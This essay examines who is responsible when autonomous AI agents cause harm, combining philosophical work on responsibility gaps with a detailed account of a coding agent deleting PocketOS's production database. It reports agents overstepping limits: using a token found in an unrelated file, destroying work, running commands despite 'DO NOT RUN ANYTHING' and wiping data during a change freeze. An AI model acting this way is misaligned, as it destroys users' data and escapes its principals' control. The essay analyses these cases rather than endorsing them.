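# Why people refuse responsibility for what autonomous agents do outside their control

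## What does it mean to refuse responsibility for an agent's action?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal without anyone approving each one. Most such agents today are language models connected to tools that let them search files, run commands, send messages or make purchases. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When an agent does damage, its principal may refuse responsibility by saying that the consequences were outside their control. This raises three questions: whether people are in fact unwilling to take responsibility for their agents, whether they are right to be, and whether anyone ends up answering for the harm.

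Several parties are usually involved in an agent's action. A developer builds the model or the agent, a deployer puts it into use and gives it access to accounts and data, and a user gives it the task. In a small firm, the deployer and the user may be the same person. Any of these parties can refuse responsibility for what the agent does, and each can usually say that another is responsible.

The dispute is older than language models. *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999) describes a hypothetical consultant who sends software agents across a network to inspect clients' servers. When one agent damages a client's system and the client sues, the consultant replies that it was out of his or her hands and the fault of the agent's developers. Heckman and Wobbrock thought "But my agent did it" was a tempting defence, but reported that legal defences of this kind had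 failed. They quoted the reason that microchips can only follow instructions, which fits a trained language model rather badly, since nobody writes out the particular steps it takes. Their forecast has held up better. They expected users to blame designers, and thought designers might have an excuse too, because nobody can reasonably foresee every way an adaptive agent will change with use.

### What a principal controls

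"Control" covers at least four different things here, and a principal can have some of them without the rest.

The principal controls the instruction by picking the task, wording it, and deciding whether to use an agent at all. The principal also controls access, meaning which files, accounts and keys the agent can reach. Agents that travel between computers often need all of their user's access rights, as Heckman and Wobbrock noted, so a principal may hand over a great deal of access for a small job.

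Control over each act is the power to approve or stop a step before it happens. Autonomous agents are meant to work without much of this control, because an agent that asks permission at every step saves its principal little time. Heckman and Wobbrock still wanted designers to slow agents down enough for people to supervise them. Control over the consequences is the power to contain or reverse what the agent did. A principal who kept a copy of a deleted file can restore it, but may never recover a payment to a stranger.

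A principal who says "it was out of my control" usually means that they didn't control the agent's act or its consequences. The obvious reply is that they gave the agent its instructions and its access.

### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsibility" has several meanings. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for an act or outcome. Answerability means owing others an explanation and a response, whether or not one is to blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay or repair, or exposure to legal punishment.

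Suppose a shop's delivery van, parked with the handbrake off, rolls down a hill and crushes a bicycle. The customer whose order brought the van to that street is part of the cause and nothing more. A passer-by who saw the van start to move, and kept quiet out of spite, deserves blame. But he did not set it rolling, he owes the cyclist no account of how the shop looks after its vans, and in many legal systems he owes no money either. The shop's new manager, who started the week after the accident, has to explain what went wrong and what the shop will change, though she caused nothing, did nothing wrong and has no personal debt. The insurer simply has to pay. (The driver may well have all four kinds at once.)

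Answering for an outcome is different from paying for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's argument that people looking for someone liable tend to stop once they have found someone to pay, and then hold no one else responsible. In her view, everyone connected with the outcome is answerable for it. She named four things that weaken this answerability: the number of people who contributed to the system, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that claim ownership of software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

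Most philosophical accounts attach at least two conditions to blame. The person must have had control over what happened (the control condition) and must have known about it or been able to foresee it (the knowledge condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third, that the person acted freely and not under compulsion. The control condition usually requires only "some control" over the outcome, so a principal can meet it without having full control. Ignorance excuses a principal only if they could not reasonably have known better.

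What a person could reasonably have known also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, onto the early internet, where it spread much faster than he had expected. Computer worms were new then, so one could at least ask whether he had been negligent, but nobody would now accept the excuse that he hadn't foreseen how fast it would spread.

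The law does not always follow these conditions. It can make an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing, or a producer who took every precaution pay anyway, so a principal may escape blame and still owe money.

### Reluctance, refusal and gap

Someone who is reluctant to answer for an agent's action would rather not do so, but this is little evidence that they will refuse, since many people answer for things they would rather not.

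To refuse responsibility for an agent's action is to make a claim that can be true or false, such as "I could not have foreseen it" or "I could not have stopped it". The first claim rests on the knowledge condition and the second on the control condition. If they are true, they rule out blame. Showing that they also cancel a duty to explain or pay takes a further argument, which people who refuse responsibility often leave out.

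A gap exists when someone should answer for a harm and nobody does. Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for the narrower case in which nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such gaps grow as people lose direct control over computers.

It is easy to confuse refusing responsibility with a gap in liability, a lack of anyone to blame, or a feeling of reluctance. A firm may refuse responsibility and a court may still make it pay, in which case there is no gap in liability. Everyone involved may be eager to help, even though none of them knew or controlled enough to deserve blame. A person may also refuse without feeling reluctant, because a lawyer told them to.

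### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small firm that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for the firm deleted its production database, the live copy those businesses depended on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from the company of the same name, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the data.

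The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account on X the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. This required an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

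This happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning people turned up at rental counters to collect their cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

In his post, Crane gave both of the usual reasons for refusing responsibility, lack of knowledge and lack of control. He wrote that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could delete volumes. Had the firm known, "we would never have stored it". He also pointed out that PocketOS was running the best model on the market, with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. He summed up the event as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup architecture, leaving the model developer's share for a later post and listing no failure by PocketOS.

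Railway treated the agent as the customer's responsibility. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had called an old endpoint (an address that accepts commands from other programs) that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, argued in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried a valid token and that Railway honoured it as it would any other.

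Abdelwahab also conceded that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to both. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but admitted that Railway did not make it obvious which to choose and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. That admission supports Crane's claim of ignorance about the token, whether or not narrower tokens existed.

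Railway also had offsite disaster backups. Cooper said his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane confirmed the recovery on Sunday, two days after the deletion. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported a remaining three-month gap in the data, but Abdelwahab wrote that the customer got everything back.

Cursor and Anthropic appear to have said nothing in public. ABC News asked both for comment and printed no reply, and The Deep Dive reported that neither had issued a statement. Their views on such cases have to be inferred from what they published earlier.

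In its 2025 security documentation, Cursor told users that its agent asks for approval by default before running any terminal command. Users could turn this off if they "accept the risk", and could block the agent from particular files. In a 2025 thread on Cursor's forum, *Permission & Security Concern!*, someone apparently on the company's staff assured a user that "You remain in control of the process" through the settings. On this view, whoever turns approval off has chosen the risk. PocketOS may not have turned it off, however. Crane does not mention which setting the firm used, and a user on the same forum complained, in *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, of a different default, under which the agent ran commands without asking.

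Anthropic had seen this sort of behaviour before it released the model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, describes a case in which an employee asked the model to submit code to GitHub but had not logged it in. The model searched an internal system, found a misplaced token that it recognised as someone else's, and used it. In another case it destroyed a user's existing changes. The model was more consistently cautious than its predecessor in test scenarios that included deleting data volumes. But in tests on graphical interfaces it often worked around obstacles without permission, even when its instructions discouraged this, which suggests that written rules may not be a reliable safeguard.

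PocketOS had some warning too. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database, with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a declared freeze on changes. As evidence against Cursor, Crane's own post lists earlier incidents with it, including one in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. Any that were public before April also make his own surprise harder to believe. Another deletion followed in September, when *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Like the worm, each publicised case makes it harder for the next principal to plead ignorance.

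| Party | What it controlled | What it could have foreseen | Whom it blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (deployer and user) | The task, the project's rules, the files within the agent's reach, any backups held elsewhere | That agents sometimes delete live data; that wiping a volume wipes its backups, as Railway's documentation stated. The token's full power was harder to see | Cursor, Railway and the backup design; it left Anthropic's share open |
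| Cursor (developer of the agent) | The agent's built-in rules, its approval settings and their defaults | That its agent might run commands against instructions, as in earlier incidents | No public statement reported; its documentation put the risk of unapproved commands on users |
| Anthropic (developer of the model) | The model's training, and the warnings published with it | That the model sometimes used credentials nobody had given it, and sometimes destroyed work | No public statement reported |
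| Railway (cloud provider) | What tokens could do, how deletion worked, the disaster backups | That anyone holding a full-access token could delete data at once, and that agents were already using its service | The customer's "rogue" AI and its broad token; it conceded that its own token flow was unclear |

Even the label "developer" is open to dispute here. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as the developer, though Anthropic built the model that generated the command.

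Crane and Railway blamed each other, but they described the act similarly. Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", and both Cooper and Abdelwahab wrote that it "decided". This is a fair description of an autonomous agent, but it also makes the agent sound like a culprit, which is close to the habit of blaming the computer that Nissenbaum had complained of. Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explained that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them, and may produce what the user seems to want. The confession is therefore weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. It also doesn't amount to answering for the harm, since the agent could not compensate anyone or rebuild any bookings.

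Crane accepted no blame, but he explained himself to his customers and helped them through the weekend. Railway accepted a little blame, restored the data and changed its product. As far as the press coverage shows, Cursor and Anthropic offered the rental businesses no explanation or repair. Liability was still unsettled when Crane posted his account. He wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel but did not say whom it might sue.

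## Does losing control of the consequences excuse the principal?

Crane defended PocketOS by pointing to what the firm did not know about its token and what it could not stop the agent from doing. As a general argument, the excuse runs:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The principal of a self-directing agent neither controlled nor could have foreseen what the agent brought about.
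3. So the principal is not to blame for it.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. But it is only about blame for the outcome. A principal who is not to blame for a deleted database may still be to blame for leaving a powerful key where an agent could find it.

### The case for the excuse

The best-known version comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who starts it accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Matthias thought that the operator gains control through the manual, and takes on responsibility with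 it.

No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that none of their commands sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover gathered the misleading data on Mars. Matthias also imagined an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Nobody programmed it to gallop, but it finds that galloping saves its battery, and then it runs into a small child.

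In Matthias's account, programmers lose control by degrees. Someone who writes a program line by line can find the faulty line and fix it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules, so its maker can only test it and watch what it does. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, and it may no longer behave as it did in testing. If it also moves around, physically or through a network, it acts where its maker can't see it. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and that blaming someone would be unjust. He also did not think society could give up such machines.

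Today's language-model agents only partly fit this picture. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, so most don't learn on the job as the rover does. But nobody can work out their behaviour from those weights, and what they do depends heavily on the files and messages they come across, as when the agent at PocketOS came across a token.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reached a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error and its orders are clear. He then asked who had committed the war crime.

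If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, whoever sends it up takes on that risk. Sparrow thought the programmers weren't to blame even without a warning, because an autonomous system can by definition choose differently from what its programmers expected. He compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders an artillery strike accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow thought the same was true of weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not of a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it.

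The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argued that holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. He saw no prospect of such a machine in the foreseeable future. Since he also believed that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for each death, he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

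Sparrow's argument helps today's principals less than they might hope. He wrote that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to artillery, so his argument doesn't excuse someone just because a machine is hard to predict. In a note, he also accepted that other people may share responsibility for the circumstances in which an autonomous agent acts, and a principal who hands out tasks and access creates many of those circumstances. On his view, a commander who expects to say "I could not control it" should not deploy the weapon.

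### Tracing blame back to the decision to deploy

A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have been unable to brake in time. People blame him anyway, because he could have chosen not to drink or not to drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A person can be to blame for something they could not control when it happened, because of an earlier choice that they could control. If tracing also applies to what autonomous agents do, the claim that the principal had no control is false, or at least is about the wrong moment.

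A person can be to blame for a harm that someone else causes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give the example of someone who sabotages another person's car and is to blame for the crash. They argue that a self-driving car's accident may likewise trace to negligent engineers who were nowhere near the road. The same reasoning applies to a principal who uses an agent in order to have an excuse, because the blame traces to the principal's choice to set up that excuse.

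Tracing requires that the principal had both control and foresight at the earlier time. Control is usually easy to show, since principals are rarely forced to deploy an agent. (An employee whose boss insists on it is an exception, but then the boss made the choice.) Foresight is harder to show. PocketOS, for example, could not have known that an agent would meet mismatched credentials one Friday, look in an unrelated file and delete that particular volume.

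Philosophers argued about this question before they applied it to machines. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas described a man who turns himself into a jerk as a teenager to become popular, and years later treats employees with contempt while laying them off. The teenager could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that the man could still be responsible for how he treated the employees, because as a teenager he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly.

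In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann apply much the same idea to AI. The user of a self-driving car does not know whether, when or where it will hit someone, but should know that hitting a cyclist is one of the limited kinds of accident it can have.

Matthias anticipated something like this reply. In a note he granted that people can predict a learning machine statistically, for example by knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance. He thought this useless for deciding who is responsible, because a statistic does not guarantee against an error. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because people can take precautions without a guarantee or a forecast of the particular error. The owner of a leaky boat, for example, can repair it without knowing which trip would sink it.

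Whether someone could have foreseen harm "of this kind" depends on how broadly the kind is described. "Something may go wrong" is too broad, because it is true of every action and would mean that everyone foresees everything. Nobody could ever have foreseen the harm if the description had to include the token, the file and the nine seconds. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether the principal could have used the description to decide what to do differently. "An agent that can reach live data may delete it" passes this test, because a firm can respond by keeping a copy somewhere the agent can't reach. Nobody could have predicted that Matthias's robot dog would learn to gallop, but the parents or the manufacturer could have foreseen that a fairly heavy machine moving around a flat might knock over a toddler at any gait.

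By this standard, PocketOS could more easily have foreseen that it might lose its data than how the loss would happen. Its ignorance of what the token could do is much more relevant to why the token was in the file than to why the firm had no recent backup of its own.

Tracing therefore defeats the excuse in many ordinary cases, but it doesn't show that every principal is to blame, as one of Matthias's own examples suggests. He described a program that looks for lung cancer in images of cells, for use in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, knowing that some healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis. Matthias thought it unjust to blame them, and most people would probably agree. But the designers had considerable control, and they are excused because they made a sensible trade for patients who would otherwise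 have had no expert at all.

### When deployment was reasonable

The difficult case for tracing is when the principal chose well and someone was harmed anyway. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a good care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. Specialists in ageing and physical therapy helped develop the robots, which adjust their pressure and speed to each person. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For reasons no one can discover, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

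*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example. The head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. She has given it sensible rules, reads its records and revises the rules when she finds a problem. The agent still exposes a confidential draft through a kind of interaction that had never come up before.

These harms trace back to a decision that had nothing wrong with it, but Lauwaert and Oimann might still hold the principal responsible. They compare the user of an AI system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew that one might happen and drove anyway. In their view, people who take a risk are responsible for it and can be punished if the harm occurs, though they need not be.

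This account of blame covers too many people. Every driver knows that driving can injure cyclists. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a sober, careful driver who has an accident, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes, is not to blame. The epilepsy example is persuasive largely because the reader suspects that the driver should have stayed at home. If the driver had instead gone years without a seizure and had a doctor's permission to drive, blaming them would seem harsh, even though they still knew there was some risk and still lost control of the car.

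So a principal escapes blame in the hard case if they took reasonable care and had a good enough reason to take the risk. This is a more demanding excuse than "it was out of my control", because the principal must be able to say what they knew, which precautions they took and why the task was worth the risk. Porter says explicitly that even a principal who was not negligent can be to blame if deploying the agent served no purpose that justified exposing others to the risk.

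Like the excuse for the early internet worm, this one can't be used indefinitely. The care home's manager can't use it for the next resident if the robots go on working unchanged. Baum and colleagues treat oversight of an agent as a repeated cycle in which the principal sets the rules, lets the agent work, inspects what it did and revises the rules. If they are right, responsibility can be traced back to more than one decision. For example, a principal who was right to deploy an agent in March may be to blame for not reading its records in April.

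### Moral luck

The way people blame one another doesn't quite fit the premise that blame requires control and foresight. That premise sounds obvious, and it has gone unquestioned so far.

Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1979) gives the classic example. Two drivers have neglected to get their brakes checked. One gets home safely. A child runs into the road in front of the other, the car doesn't stop in time, and the child dies. The drivers were equally careless, and neither controlled whether a child would be there. Yet most people blame the second driver much more, and he will probably blame himself much more too. Nagel saw a conflict between this habit and the principle, which most people also accept, that nobody deserves moral judgement for things beyond their control.

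One solution is to keep the principle that people are to blame only for what they control, and stop blaming the second driver more than the first. The two are then equally blameworthy, and the second has had worse luck. (Michael Zimmerman suggested in 2002 that the second driver is to blame for more things, though not more to blame.) On this view, a principal whose agent has done great damage is no more to blame than others who were equally careless, but is still to blame for the carelessness. If PocketOS was careless with its keys and backups, it is as blameworthy as every firm that did the same and lost nothing.

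The other option is to trust the habit and accept that an outcome can add to a person's blame even though luck decided it. The premise is then false as it stands, and a careless principal whose agent wipes a database is more to blame than an equally careless one whose agent doesn't.

Whichever answer is right, careless principals are to blame for something and careful ones are not. Nagel also considered a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. He will feel terrible, a feeling Bernard Williams called agent-regret, but he has no carelessness to blame himself for. Bad luck seems able to increase the blame a person already deserves, but not to make a blameless person blameworthy.

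Nagel's broader worry was that luck affects not only the results of what people do but also their temperament, the situations they meet and the causes that made them who they are. If people were to blame only for what they controlled all the way back, nobody would be to blame for anything. A principal who accepts no blame without full control of the outcome is therefore relying on an excuse that would also clear a burglar. The control condition is believable only in its usual form, which requires some control, and the principal of an agent has some.

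Baum and colleagues point out that when a principal sets an agent's rules in advance, without knowing what will come up, her luck lies in whether the rules happen to cover the situations that arise, and no longer in one action at a time. Baum and colleagues don't treat this kind of bad luck as proof that the rules were inadequate.

### Dogs, employees, lifts and soldiers

People were responsible for things that act on their own long before computers, and they tend to cite those older cases when they discuss the new ones. The verdicts differ from case to case because they depend on different features.

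If a dog that has always been gentle bites a visitor, few people will blame the owner, though they will expect an apology and perhaps an offer to pay the doctor. If the same dog bit someone last month and the owner still lets it run loose, they will blame the owner much more. The owner didn't control the dog's jaws either time, but now knows what the dog is like and has a lead. A principal who has read about other agents deleting databases falls between these two cases, like an owner who knows that another dog of the same breed has bitten someone.

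The usual reasons for making an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing are that the employer started the work and profits from it, and both apply to a firm that uses an AI agent. But these reasons do little to show that the employer did wrong. An employee who is at fault can also be blamed, whereas an AI agent can't.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. Matthias argued that the manufacturer was not responsible because it could neither have predicted nor prevented this, though he conceded that it might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Few people would blame the building's owner either, but few would blame the owner if an old-fashioned lift got stuck, which suggests that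 the learning has little to do with it. Delays are a normal and mostly minor risk of lifts, and it was reasonable for the owner to have one. If the lift instead learned to save time by closing its doors sooner, and broke someone's arm, people would immediately ask who had allowed it to experiment with the doors. Lack of control sounds like a much weaker excuse in this case, even though the owner and manufacturer have no more control over what the lift learns than they did in the first.

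Military commanders come closest to accepting responsibility for everything. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, quotes the United States Army's rule that "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". This responsibility comes with the role, which officers accept knowing the rule and which gives them authority over their soldiers' orders. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, similarly propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for robots in advance. Someone who accepts this responsibility must certainly answer for what goes wrong. It is less clear that accepting it makes them blameworthy for an act they could not have prevented, and Sparrow objected that punishing officers for such acts would be unfair.

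Better records don't remove the difficulty. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department training centre, argues that an AI system's audit trail provides the evidence for holding a commander to account, and that the ethical problem lies in systems whose behaviour is not predictable enough. A good log would show what the commander ordered and knew, but we would still have to judge whether it was reasonable to rely on the system.

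Both sides of the debate have used child soldiers as an example. Sparrow used child armies to illustrate killing for which nobody is responsible, since the children are too young to be responsible and their officers don't control them. Lauwaert and Oimann think that most people would hold the officer responsible. They are surely right, but the example is a poor guide to most AI agents, because sending a child into battle is wrong in itself. The officer has done something terrible before anyone fires a shot, while someone who asks a coding agent to tidy up a test environment has done nothing wrong by asking.

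### Replies that deny or recast the gap

If careful principals escape blame and machines can't be blamed, nobody will be to blame for some harms. Several philosophers deny that this leaves a gap in responsibility, or that the gap matters.

Himmelreich argues that Sparrow and Matthias overlooked a kind of control that commanders do have. He says that a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave the order and would not occur if they didn't. (He offers this as one sufficient kind of control, and leaves room for others.)

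Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol an area and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target. The commander did not control whether these soldiers died, because in some similar situations the same order would have led to no mistake. But giving the order always creates a risk that the drone will kill people it shouldn't, and that risk is absent without the order. The commander therefore controls the risk, provided that keeping the drone at home was a real option. Himmelreich thinks this control is enough to ground part of the commander's responsibility.

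This is a good answer to the excuse "I had no control". It is a weaker answer to the dead soldiers' families, who want to know who is responsible for the deaths, because controlling a risk is not obviously the same as being responsible for what results from it. Every commander who sends out a drone controls a risk in this sense, including those who were right to send it. Himmelreich also sets foresight aside. So his argument removes one ground for the excuse, but whether the commander is to blame still depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and worth taking.

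Porter takes almost the opposite approach, accepting that principals sometimes lack both control and knowledge. Porter argues that what a delegate does is attributable to the people who delegated the task, meaning that it is a proper basis for judging them morally. This applies both to the person who uses the system on the ground and to those higher up who designed and approved it for that task. Whether they are to blame is a separate question, which depends on their care and their purpose.

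A defender of the excuse can accept nearly all of this, because the excuse is only about blame. If the care home was careful and its purpose was good, then on Porter's account Tom's injury is attributable to the people who chose and designed the robot, but they are not blameworthy. The principal can no longer say that the harm has nothing to do with them, which some who use the excuse would also like to say.

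Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that any responsibility gap would result from human choices rather than from the nature of the technology. People would have to decide to build and release machines they can't control, and also agree that nobody will be responsible for them. Someone could accept the machines and still reject that agreement. Johnson notes that societies already hold people responsible for things they don't control, as under strict liability, and that the public expects engineers to account for what they make.

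People have now released such machines, which was still largely a prediction when Johnson wrote. Her point about the agreement still stands, and Matthias may have moved towards it. According to the Irish Times's summary (2023), his later view was that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. But his original worry was about justice. He never denied that a society could pick someone to hold responsible, but he thought it would be unfair to pick a person without enough control. The existence of such a practice doesn't make it fair. Johnson is mostly concerned with accountability, where the unfairness is smaller because asking someone to explain what happened burdens them less than condemning them for it.

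Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible is a flexible process that takes several forms and can adapt to include new technologies. People can demand an explanation, or correct and restrict whatever caused the harm, and they can do some of this to machines. That seems true, but it helps less with the human principal. The developer may prevent another accident by retraining the model or switching it off, while the principal still refuses to answer for the one that happened.

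In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asked why anyone should worry about responsibility gaps, if they exist. He challenged those who believe in gaps to say more precisely when they occur, and argued that the main fears about them, including Sparrow's fear about just war, are weaker than they seem. Lauwaert and Oimann don't think a gap is inevitable, but suggest that one might be tolerable. Blame serves partly to stop people from repeating a wrong and partly to affirm the victim's worth. A programmer may achieve the first by repairing the system, without anyone being a candidate for punishment, and a funeral can achieve the second.

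These points are useful reminders that blame is a means as well as an end, but they depend on someone doing the repairs. A programmer can fix the system only if the firm pays for the work, and a firm that expects no blame has less reason to pay. A funeral honours the dead but does not explain their deaths to the family. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished four responsibility gaps, and showing that one is harmless would not show that the others are.

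The most radical reply is that a responsibility gap is impossible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define one as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, yet no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone, so the definition contradicts itself. They think people believe in gaps because they forget that some harms are accidents, or overlook someone further back who is indirectly to blame. People also ask how much blame a human adult would deserve for the same act, when a young child would be a better comparison.

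The argument works against that definition, but Sparrow's worry doesn't depend on it. He claimed that justice in war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. That requirement can go unmet without contradiction, just as a ship can lack the lifeboats it ought to have. Baum and colleagues instead expect an abundance of responsible parties, but by responsibility they mean a duty to give an answer, which can exist without blame.

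Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about "control gaps". An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The drunk driver has a control gap, and so does a machine whose makers have not prepared it for situations it is likely to meet. Both expose other people to an unacceptably high risk, so the people who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to close such gaps before anyone gets hurt. When someone with that duty says "it was out of my control", they may be admitting that they failed to meet it rather than offering an excuse.

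How much control is enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account is less helpful on that question. They reason that if an accident was blameless, the risk must have been acceptable. That can't be right in general, because a driver whose brakes someone has secretly cut is blameless but far more dangerous than anyone should be on a road. The acceptable level of risk has to be set some other way. For cars, it is based on driving tests, inspections and decades of accident figures. A firm deciding whether to give an agent access to its production data has much less evidence.

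## Can someone owe a response for harm they did not control?

A principal who took reasonable care, and had a good enough reason to use an agent, is not to blame for a harm that happens anyway. But many people would think badly of a principal who, because the harm wasn't their fault, didn't explain what happened, apologise or offer to help. Several philosophers have tried to say why, while still holding that the principal is not to blame for the harm.

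### The lorry driver and the broken vase

The usual starting point is agent-regret, which Bernard Williams illustrates with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about the accident will be sorry that it happened, but only the driver can be sorry that he did it. He will probably want to make up for it somehow, and other people would find it disturbing if he felt no such regret.

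In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman (2014) describes agent-regret as something like self-reproach, which is odd in a driver who has done nothing wrong. If it is only a natural reaction to a horrible experience, we can infer little from it about what the driver owes anyone.

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, argues that there is more to responsibility than blame. Her main example is a driver who neglected his brakes and killed a child. She imagines him reasoning that thousands of people neglect their brakes and that he is no worse than they are. Wolf thinks he may be right about how much blame he deserves, but she is disturbed that he regards the child's death as having little to do with him, as if he were connected only to what he had willed.

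In Wolf's view, he lacks a "virtue with no name". People who have it expect to answer for what they do, and they interpret "what they do" broadly when they stand to lose something by it. They offer to pay for a vase they broke even if it isn't clear they were at fault, and apologise for an accidental insult instead of getting defensive. Wolf suggests the same virtue may lead someone to pay for a vase their child broke, or to accept the blame for harm done by an organisation they run.

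Generosity is part of this virtue, but it doesn't explain why we expect the person who broke the vase to offer to pay, and would be puzzled or even annoyed if a bystander insisted on paying. Wolf's explanation is that people constantly affect one another by accident, and that someone who cared only about intentions would live at a distance from everyone else. She considers this as much a matter of psychological health as of morality.

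Wolf doesn't think the child's death makes the driver more to blame, and she expects his friends to remind him how small his fault was. She also thinks people can take on too much responsibility.

A principal could accept all of this and still ask why an AI agent's act should count as their own, since the lorry driver was at least the one driving. Wolf's examples of the child and the organisation come closest to an answer, but she introduces them with a "perhaps". Her account also gives the victim little recourse, because the victim can think less of a principal who lacks this virtue, but nobody can demand generosity as a right.

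### A duty to take responsibility

David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011) that people are sometimes morally required to take responsibility for things they did not control. He distinguishes this from already being responsible. He thinks people can, by an act of will, make themselves responsible for what their child or country did, or for effects of their own acts that they neither intended nor foresaw. They can do this only within the "penumbra" of their agency, the area just around what they clearly did, so they cannot take responsibility for the movements of the planets.

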